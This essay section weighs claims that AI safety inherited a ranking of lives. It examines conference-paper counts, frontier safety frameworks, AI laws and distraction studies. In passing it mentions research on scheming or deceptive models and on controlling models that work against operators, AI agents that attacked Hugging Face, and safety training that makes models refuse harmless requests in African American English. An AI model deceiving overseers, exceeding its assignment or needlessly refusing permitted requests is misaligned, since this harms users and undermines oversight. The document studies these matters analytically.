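We can test how much the case for preventing catastrophe depends on longtermism by leaving future people out. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths. This count excludes posthumans and people not yet born, and a farmer in Malawi counts as much as a programmer in California. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%, far higher than one in 1,000.

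Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this kind of case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They object that the usual longtermist argument would also require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and no democratic government could act on that. They instead use the standard cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and pollution, and conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They also think such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

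American agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. A programme that removed a one-in-1,000 chance that all 340 million Americans would die would prevent 340,000 expected deaths and be worth about $3.4 trillion to the United States alone. Removing only a hundredth of that chance would still be worth about $34 billion. A sceptic can say that the real chance is much lower, or that nobody knows whether any programme would reduce it. Those are good questions about AI and governments, but the sceptic can't answer them by criticising longtermism.

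Cost-benefit analysis has biases too. The calculation above ignores everyone outside the United States. Economists often base the value of preventing a death on what people would pay to avoid risks, and rich people can pay more. In the 1990s, economists contributing to a report by the UN's climate panel valued a death in a poor country at a small fraction of a death in a rich one, and developing countries protested. Their method ranked lives by income, and transhumanism had no part in it. A government can avoid this by using the same value for everyone. Even then, counting deaths will miss most of what Silva and Oduro care about, since much of the harm from discrimination is to people who survive it.

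Some conclusions do depend on longtermism. A war that kills everyone is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people if only living people count, but more than a million times worse if 10¹⁶ future lives count too. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means 8 expected deaths among people now alive, but the loss of 10 million expected future lives. And if humanity stagnated without anyone dying early, people alive today might lose little or nothing.

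A practical example is a sealed refuge that could keep a few hundred people alive through a catastrophe. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending very little on it because it would save so few of the people now living, while a longtermist might think it one of the best things a government could build. Somebody would also have to decide who went inside. Choosing survivors for the intelligence they might pass on would be eugenics in Galton's sense, which planners could avoid by drawing lots for most of the places.

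## What AI safety research studies and leaves out

Researchers who set a high bar for catastrophe can still study smaller disasters, but they can also ignore them through the questions they choose. If the old ranking of lives survived in AI safety, it might survive in those choices, with researchers saying nothing false about Black people because they never study them. Silva and Oduro counted papers to find out whether this has happened, and they think it has.

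### 69,290 abstracts

Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four large machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers, three language technology conferences 21.1%, and three small conferences on ethics and society 2.5%.

A language model sorted the papers in two stages. It first put each one in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else. It kept doubtful cases, and 8,374 papers passed as ethics or safety. In the second stage, the model used a longer prompt to judge how central ethics or safety was to each paper, and the study dropped those in which it was only a side note. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each of these, the model recorded the methods, whether the abstract mentioned any harm from AI to people or social groups, and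 how it treated race.

A second model, from a different family, repeated the work on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper, and almost always on whether an abstract named Black communities. They agreed less often, on 85% of papers, about how central the concern was. Much of that agreement could have been chance, and their score after correcting for it was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the two researchers then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and found the study's model right on 96. Nobody checked papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes they shared are still in the data.

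| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Mention race | 8 papers | 442 papers |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

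Safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, mostly after 2023, and overtook ethics in 2025. Six of the eight safety papers that mention race do so only because it is a label in a dataset. Another is about a method for interpreting image generators, which the researchers also used to look for bias. The last is about what Indigenous thought implies for controlling AGI.

### What the counts support

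The counts don't show that safety research crowded out research on discrimination. Ethics rose from just under 5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6% in 2025. Papers that treat race as a central or substantial topic rose from 17 to 69, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. Safety may still have taken money or political attention from ethics, which paper counts don't measure.

Some of the contrast comes from how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition from AI companies' safety frameworks, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. They classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a much simpler account, on which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety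 research. They argue that this account is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk. On that account, most of the 4,226 ethics papers would be safety papers, including most of the 77 that name Black communities.

The choice of definition makes a large difference. Roytburg and Miller sorted many of the same papers using a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% that way. They classed about 180 as ethics and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning.

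Silva and Oduro admit that their finding about race is "partly true by construction", and they add three measures meant not to depend on how they labelled a paper:

- How often safety papers engage with race at all. This catches a safety paper that brings up race in passing. It isn't fully independent of the labels, though, because the papers most likely to discuss race had already gone to ethics.
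- Which vocabulary an abstract uses for racial harm. Only 3 of the 254 papers with race as a central or substantial topic describe the harm in terms of safety. This is better evidence of a gap between the fields, but "bias" and "fairness" are the ordinary words for the subject, and researchers who use them needn't think the harm is minor.
- Where the papers appear. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254. No classifier decides where a paper appears, but we would expect a conference founded to discuss fairness to attract papers about race.

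When abstracts were coded for mentions of harm to people, a warning about catastrophic risk did not count unless the abstract mentioned something else. A paper about preventing everyone's death could therefore be among the 89% coded as mentioning no harm. The 11% figure measures interest in particular social harms and is little evidence of whether safety researchers care what happens to people.

Together, these results show that safety papers at major conferences hardly ever discuss race and seldom identify who might be harmed. Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". To show that, they would need to find safety papers that treat similar harms to white people as catastrophes, but they found that safety papers rarely discuss present harms to anyone.

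They also coded race only in ethics and safety papers, so they can't say whether safety is worse than the rest of machine learning, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The seven machine learning and language conferences accepted 67,582 papers, and 34 of the papers naming Black communities appeared there, or about one in 2,000. At that rate, about one of the 2,119 safety papers at those conferences would name Black communities, so finding none is not evidence of special neglect. The true rate could be somewhat higher, since nobody looked for race in the other papers. A critic can fairly reply that people who promise to protect humanity should do better than the average machine learning researcher. But then her complaint applies to machine learning generally, most of which has no connection with transhumanism.

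### Only 28 papers on the headline dangers

Little of this research is about the dangers that AI safety is known for. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about models that scheme or deceive (14), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), ways to control a model that may be working against its operators (2), or biological weapons (1). Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training together account for 72%.

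This counts against the claim that the movement's founders set the research agenda. If the field had inherited Bostrom's preoccupations unchanged, we would expect a great deal of work on deception and loss of control. It also counts against the claim that safety researchers are too busy preventing extinction to study discrimination.

Part of the explanation is that the study left out preprints, journals, workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face would not have counted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that researchers often discuss the latest safety work in preprints and blogs, and that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to safety alone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*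 describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. The percentages also reflect only each paper's main topic, so a paper that examines a model's internals for signs of deception might count as interpretability.

If all this excuses the 1.3%, it also partly excuses the silence about race, because conference papers would then be a poor guide to what the movement cares about. The excuse is weaker for race because the movement's forums and companies' reports contain long discussions of deceptive AI, but nobody has pointed to a comparable body of safety work on racism.

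Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh covered some of the missing material. Their 1,780 safety papers include work from 35 organisations, among them Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, Yudkowsky's institute, Anthropic and METR. They compared these with 1,770 papers from the two largest ethics conferences. The most common concerns in the safety papers were still mundane, such as badly specified systems, overfitting and unreliable benchmarks. Words like "injustice" and "disparity" appeared almost only in the ethics papers. But the two fields share several interests, including transparency and the misuse of AI, and safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts. Some of this convergence may come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike.

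### How a movement could pass on its questions

A founder's priorities can reach a new researcher without anyone holding eugenic views. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. She realises only then that the community that influenced her decisions is also shaping how industry and policymakers think about AI.

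Money helped the community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, and many of its grants strengthened effective altruist and longtermist groups. The fund dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community continued. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the same study on the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document and share their work so that outsiders can challenge it.

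This account plausibly explains how people come to share a set of questions, and so how the claimed inheritance could happen. But the student in the example inherits a worry about extinction, which she could pick up from the book and the forums without adopting any view about which people matter more.

Roytburg and Miller offer evidence from papers' author lists that the two fields are separated. They found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field. They also measured how many steps apart researchers are through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected, modestly below the 21.5% expected if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the same people.

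Roytburg and Miller's most striking claim is that communication between the fields depends on a few people, since 88% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers run through the best-connected 5% of authors. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is 86%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the ordinary structure of scientific collaboration, in which a few people have many co-authors. 51% of authors with at least two papers count as "mixed" because they used keywords from both fields. That may overstate how many work in both, because a single stray keyword is enough to qualify, but the fields do appear to overlap. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. None of their measurements bears on whether the institutions have a eugenic past.

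### Five explanations for the same gap

Silva and Oduro made three predictions and said what results would contradict them. They predicted that research on racial harm would not appear at the conferences where safety researchers publish, that safety researchers would rely more on measurements of models than on studies of people, and that abstracts would describe racial harm as bias. All three predictions held, but several explanations that don't involve eugenics would lead us to expect the same results.

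| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenic inheritance | Researchers with ties to the movement neglect harm to Black people more than colleagues without ties do, and more than they neglect similar harms to others | The two groups of researchers don't differ, or those with ties neglect everyone's present harms equally |
| Division of labour | Ethics researchers leave safety's topics alone too, and each side uses the other's findings | Safety researchers never cite ethics findings about their own methods |
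| Technical training | Computer scientists pick problems they can score automatically, whichever field they are in | Safety papers with social scientists as co-authors look like all the others |
| Funders' priorities | Topics follow grants after a delay | Topics grow without grants, or get grants and don't grow |
| What conferences reward | The same people write about different things in preprints and blogs | Reviewers accept papers about affected people as readily as papers about models |

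The best evidence so far comes from comparing ethics papers across conferences. Nearly 10% of ethics papers at the three ethics conferences treat race as a central or substantial topic, compared with about 4% at the machine learning and language conferences. Almost half the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the biggest machine learning conferences, are about privacy, which lends itself to theorems and benchmarks. AI safety's critics usually hold up ethics as the alternative field, so safety's ancestry can't easily explain why race is scarcer in the ethics papers at machine learning and language conferences. Either reviewers at these conferences prefer other subjects or the people who submit there do.

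Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a more pointed version of this explanation, in which the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science publications. The comparison between conferences is consistent with that version, but equally consistent with reviewers just preferring theorems.

The effects of technical training are hard to separate from the effects of what conferences reward, because computer scientists both write and review the papers. Safety recruits directly from technical fields. *Math for AI safety* (2026), for example, invites mathematicians to choose "a problem whose language already feels like home". That is sensible advice for someone proving theorems, but a mathematician who follows it is unlikely to interview people about how a chatbot treats them. More than two-thirds of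 ethics papers also use automated metrics, so safety research isn't alone in relying on them.

The omissions in ethics research give some support to the view that the two fields divide the work between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that self-improving AI, collusion between AI agents and tampering with training rewards appear almost exclusively in safety papers. Nobody concludes from this that ethics researchers don't care whether AI agents collude. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that when one field handles fairness and the other alignment, problems that involve both can be neglected.

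The evidence on funders is the weakest. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post with a dataset running to June 2026, finds that money and research attention usually don't match. Interpretability received only about $1 million in the grants it itemises, yet it is the most common topic in the conference papers. Evaluations received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, while the conferences published 11 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities in six years. This seems to count against the idea that topics follow grants, but grants leave out what companies pay their own staff, and Anthropic does a lot of interpretability research. The post's author also warns that the dataset reflects how thoroughly they searched each period. The dataset does suggest a way to test the idea, because government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If effective altruist donors were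 keeping race off the agenda, researchers with government grants should now be more willing to study it.

These explanations can overlap. If a donor reads Bostrom and then funds research on extinction, the grant passes on Bostrom's priorities, and that history helps explain why the two fields divided their work where they did. But prioritizing research on extinction doesn't require ranking races. On present evidence, conference incentives and researchers' training explain the gap at least as well as eugenic descent does, and they also explain why ethics papers change when they appear in the same venues.

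### Comparing researchers with and without ties

A more direct test would compare safety researchers inside and outside the movement. Someone could record which of the people who wrote the 2,182 papers had received a grant from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), joined one of the movement's training programmes or posted regularly on its forums. They could then match papers by conference, year and topic, and see whether researchers with these ties write less about harm to people.

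Only eight papers mention race, which is too few to show whether authors' ties to the movement affect what they write about. Suppose half of all the papers have authors with ties, and that two of the eight come from that half and six from the other. Even if ties made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. Mentions of harm to people would make a better test, because 246 safety papers contain them. If 100 of those came from authors with ties and 146 from the rest, the split would be unlikely to be due to chance.

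If the test did find such a difference, it might be because people who already cared less about discrimination were more likely to join, so it would help to follow the same researchers before and after they joined. It would also matter which harms they neglected. If they wrote less about surveillance, fraud and lost jobs as well as racism, a belief that extinction comes first would explain the pattern without any ranking of people. The eugenic explanation would look much stronger if they wrote about the first three as often as anyone else and avoided only harms to Black or disabled people. Silva and Oduro could also easily run their prompt about race on a sample of the papers they classed as general machine learning, which would replace the rough baseline above with a proper one.

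### Safety training and African American English

Researchers can fill some of the gap before anyone settles what caused it. The clearest case is the effect of safety measures on speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro list papers which found that toxicity classifiers, methods for making language models less toxic, and alignment training can all harm racialised users, especially speakers of this dialect. A filter that treats a dialect's ordinary words as abuse will block harmless messages. Safety researchers build or use these tools, yet the papers about the harm all present it as an ethics problem.

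A laboratory could measure this fairly easily. It could ask speakers of African American English to write several hundred harmless requests in their own words, ask other people to write the same requests in standard English, and send both sets to a model before and after safety training. If the model refused 1% of each set before training, then 3% of the standard English requests and 7% of the others afterward, training would have added two percentage points of needless refusals for standard English and six for African American English. An overall average could hide this difference. If one message in twenty were in African American English, the total refusal rate after training would be 3.2%, close to the 3% for standard English alone.

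Speakers of the dialect should write the requests themselves, because a language model's imitation may be a caricature. This would then be a study of people, and only about 1% of safety papers include one.

Repeating the experiment with dangerous requests should interest someone who cares only about misuse. A red team that writes all its attacks in standard English doesn't know whether the model's safeguards work when people phrase things differently. If the model refuses too many harmless requests in one dialect and too few dangerous ones, its training has probably taught it to respond more to wording than to what is being asked, and its developers would want to fix that for every user.

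## Which AI harms laws and company rules cover

If a laboratory ran that dialect experiment, found a large gap and released the model anyway, it would seldom be breaking its own safety policy. Since 2023, AI companies have published documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if a test goes badly. These frameworks and the laws that resemble them determine which harms someone must act on, so if AI safety did inherit a ranking of lives, it could do a lot of damage there.

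### What makes a company act

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds: the company names something dangerous that a model might be able to do, tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model can do it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI says it won't release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the "Critical" threshold, which requires safeguards even during development.

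Nine of the twelve frameworks have such thresholds, mostly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few also cover loss of control, and Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation, but none of the nine lists discrimination.

Silva and Oduro identify two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, but neither is among the nine companies with thresholds. They say that discrimination at scale leads to mandatory review by NVIDIA's ethics committee. But NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), ties that review to a model's class, which depends on its use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model goes in the highest of the five classes because nobody can list in advance what it might do, so it needs the committee's approval whether or not it discriminates. NVIDIA also said that it wasn't developing any frontier models at the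 time.

NVIDIA's engineers score each hazard out of 64 with this formula:

frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability)

A frequent, permanent and sudden harm with middling scores in the last bracket gets 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 32. If the same harm builds up gradually, it gets 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. Discrimination in lending or hiring usually builds up gradually, so it tends to score lower. The formula also has no term for how many people a hazard harms, or which people.

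Cohere (2025) goes further in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*. In one example, a model summarises job applicants' résumés for a hiring manager, and Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high. It rates the likelihood that somebody will use its models to write malware as low. Cohere sells to businesses, and the law may forbid them to make discriminatory decisions. When it announced the framework, Cohere said it was "not focused on speculative risks". But a company can name a harm without managing it well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve companies on risk management, and Cohere came last with 8%, against a median of 18%.

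The critics have some evidence here, because METR, an organisation within AI safety, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and so supplied the template. But Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have much weaker ties to the movement than Anthropic does, and their lists of dangers are about the same as Anthropic's or shorter. Many of these companies made their commitments at a summit that governments held in Seoul in 2024. Cohere's customers explain its wider list at least as well as its intellectual ancestry does.

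The omission also has a practical reason. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it can explain how to make a pathogen, but discrimination in hiring depends largely on how an employer uses the model. That is a good reason to leave discrimination to other rules, if such rules exist.

### Laws on discrimination and laws on catastrophe

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers both kinds of harm in separate parts. One part applies to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending, education and policing. It requires the makers of these systems to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and some of the organisations that use them to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The other part requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to fundamental rights.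 METR's sample policy, *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), repeats that phrase. But the voluntary code of practice for developers lists only four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to delay its duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems by two years. The European Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models, which took effect that August. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk duties, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The French and German governments also favoured a delay. The law postponing the high-risk duties came into force on 27 July 2026, a week before many of them were due to start.

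The American states show a similar contrast:

| Law | Main duties | Covers discrimination? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Check data for bias, manage risks, keep records | Yes | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Only if a developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
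| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Take care to prevent discrimination, assess impacts every year | Yes | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, offer human review | Only indirectly | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

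California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve an AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This threshold is far lower than Bostrom's, since 51 deaths fall far short of extinction. But a hiring program that wrongly rejected a million Black applicants wouldn't meet the definition, because it wouldn't kill anyone or damage property.

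New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, also due to start in 2027, requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

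Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive law on AI discrimination, in May 2024. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* describes sustained opposition from companies, which called the law unworkable and said it would burden small firms most. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) recounts the events of 2026. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to redesign its chatbot to express the state's view of fairness. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the duty would make companies violate the Fourteenth Amendment by taking race and sex into account. A judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it within eight days, by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1 in the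 two chambers.

Colorado's replacement law requires more than notice, so Tech Times's label "notice-only" is slightly unfair. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) explains that employers must keep records for three years, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and provide for human review. They no longer have to run risk management programmes or assess the software's effects in advance, so the rejected applicant has to spot the problem. Even the remaining requirements may be delayed. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the detailed rules on 26 October.

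The critics are right that several laws about catastrophe have gone ahead while two major laws about discrimination have stalled. But opponents of the Colorado law objected on grounds of free speech, equal protection and cost, and these objections didn't depend on extinction mattering more. The European companies also wanted to delay the duties on the most capable models, and President Trump opposes state regulation of AI in general. The rules on catastrophe may have survived partly because they apply to a handful of developers, whereas a law on hiring software applies to thousands of employers, who can complain to their legislators.

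The critics could reply that xAI publishes a framework on weapons and loss of control while suing to avoid a duty on discrimination. This looks like what Gebru and Torres describe when they say companies use the language of safety to evade accountability. xAI's conduct is evidence about its priorities, but it doesn't show that legislators gave way because they worried about extinction.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

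*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge of distraction into premises. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and these draw attention away from the harms AI causes today. The first premise may get the cause wrong, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. The second doesn't necessarily hold either, since a bigger industry might attract more scrutiny of its present harms.

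In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the simpler claim that reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

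Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. Regardless of what they had read, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and they rated immediate harms as more likely.

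The results on how much immediate harms would matter were less consistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this just missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). In the third experiment the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. Judging from the reported P-value, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far when it cites the paper as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not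 true".

The experiments also didn't force participants to choose between risks. Participants could rate extinction and discrimination 9 out of 10 each, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. An official who is as concerned about discrimination as she was last year may still drop a bill on it because a minister wants one on catastrophic risk. Reading five headlines once is also a poor substitute for years of exposure to lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the study similarly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open distraction's effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

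There is little evidence on this question. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought catastrophic risks were unlikely but impossible to rule out. It had evidently heard a lot about extinction but still focused on other problems. In October 2026, seven months after the RAISE Act, New York's governor signed a law that restricts manipulative chatbots for children. Since the same month, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according to Mills. Legislatures can clearly pass laws on both catastrophic and immediate harms, though none of these examples concerns discrimination.

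Newsrooms have often resisted talk of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today, and a critical article in The Washington Post followed a week later. Editorials don't show how many reporters moved from one subject to the other. Someone could find out by comparing the number of stories about biased software before and after the extinction warnings of 2023 with the number about other kinds of discrimination over the same years.

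*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that funding hasn't moved away from current harms. This is plausible for some private donors. An effective altruist who gives to AI safety might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, not research on biased software. It's less plausible for a government department with a fixed AI budget, which has to cut one programme to expand another. To check the claim, we would need to know what such departments, and the foundations that paid for AI ethics before 2023, have funded since.

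Experts don't appear to agree that extinction is the most worrying AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for the period to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

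Some campaigners against catastrophic risk even think that talking about extinction doesn't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They recommend emphasising jobs, relationships and mental health, because warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public action. But a movement doesn't need the public if it can persuade a few ministers and chief executives. Geoffrey Hinton's remark to Rolling Stone that a digital intelligence replacing us was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination mattered because such people were also listening.

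### Building systems with defined tasks

Gebru and Torres's advice to build systems with defined tasks instead of AGI is based on ordinary engineering practice. To test a system, someone has to reproduce the conditions in which people will use it and decide what would count as a failure. Nobody can do either completely if the system has no particular purpose.

If a hospital wants software to transcribe doctors' notes, engineers can test it on 3,000 recordings that are typical of the hospital, with its accents and background noise. If they find no dangerous errors, they can be about 95% confident that the software makes such errors in fewer than one recording in 1,000 (three divided by the number of tests). But this holds only for recordings like the ones they tested. A chatbot might write computer code for one person and advise a suicidal teenager the next moment, so engineers can't draw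 a typical sample of its uses, and even a million successful tests wouldn't give the same assurance.

NVIDIA makes the same argument without mentioning eugenics. Simkin and colleagues write that frontier models are hard to assess because the conditions of their use are open-ended. NVIDIA therefore lets engineers move a model from the top risk class to the one below if they test it within well-defined conditions and then technically restrict it to those conditions. NVIDIA sells the chips on which companies train general models, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. Someone who rejects every step of the history Gebru and Torres trace from Galton to Bostrom can still accept their engineering advice.

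That advice has limits. Software with a well-defined task can still do harm, for example by discriminating when it screens job applicants. A narrow system can also be catastrophic. G42's framework mentions biological design tools, which have a clear purpose but might still help somebody make a weapon. Giving a general system a narrow instruction isn't enough either, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a specific assignment. The restriction has to be built into what the system can do or reach, as NVIDIA's rule requires. Narrow systems also wouldn't meet every need, because people use general chatbots for many things that no company would build a separate product for.

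Many people in AI safety want to slow the development of the most capable systems, and the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is one of several calls to do so. In 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that people can do so safely.

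These calls overlap with what Gebru and Torres want, since either policy would stop a company from training a much larger general model next year. But a pause ends when the time runs out or when researchers show that the next system is safe, whereas Gebru and Torres object to the goal itself. They would presumably let a company build a very powerful system for one purpose, such as designing proteins, as fast as it liked, while many safety researchers would want to check that it couldn't design a pathogen. A government could both limit the size of general models and test narrow ones in dangerous fields. None of the laws in the table limits the size of general models. They mainly require developers of large models to assess risks, publish their plans and report what goes wrong.

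### Auditing a safety policy for inherited bias

India's sterilisation campaign shows that a policy can't be judged by how decent its language is. An auditor who suspects a safety policy of inherited bias should first separate the harms that trigger action from those the policy only mentions. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks mention discrimination, but neither sets a level of discrimination at which the company must withhold a model.

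Such a level isn't hard to devise. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. If software recommends 30% of white applicants and 21% of equally qualified Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, and a company that had adopted the rule would have to investigate. The auditor should also consider whether another law covers the harm. Civil rights law still forbids employers to discriminate, whatever software they use, but it is mostly enforced after somebody has lost a job and sued. A developer in Colorado can no longer rely on a state law to make employers look for discrimination beforehand.

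Triggers that look neutral need checking too. California counts property damage toward a $1 billion threshold, and rich people have more property. A cyberattack that costs each household $100,000 reaches the threshold after hitting 10,000 households. One that costs poorer households $10,000 each has to hit 100,000 of them, even though the loss may hurt them more. This clause could have been written without any eugenic influence. Better evidence of inherited bias would be a policy that required action when a model gave bad medical advice to most patients, but not when the bad advice went only to Black or disabled patients.

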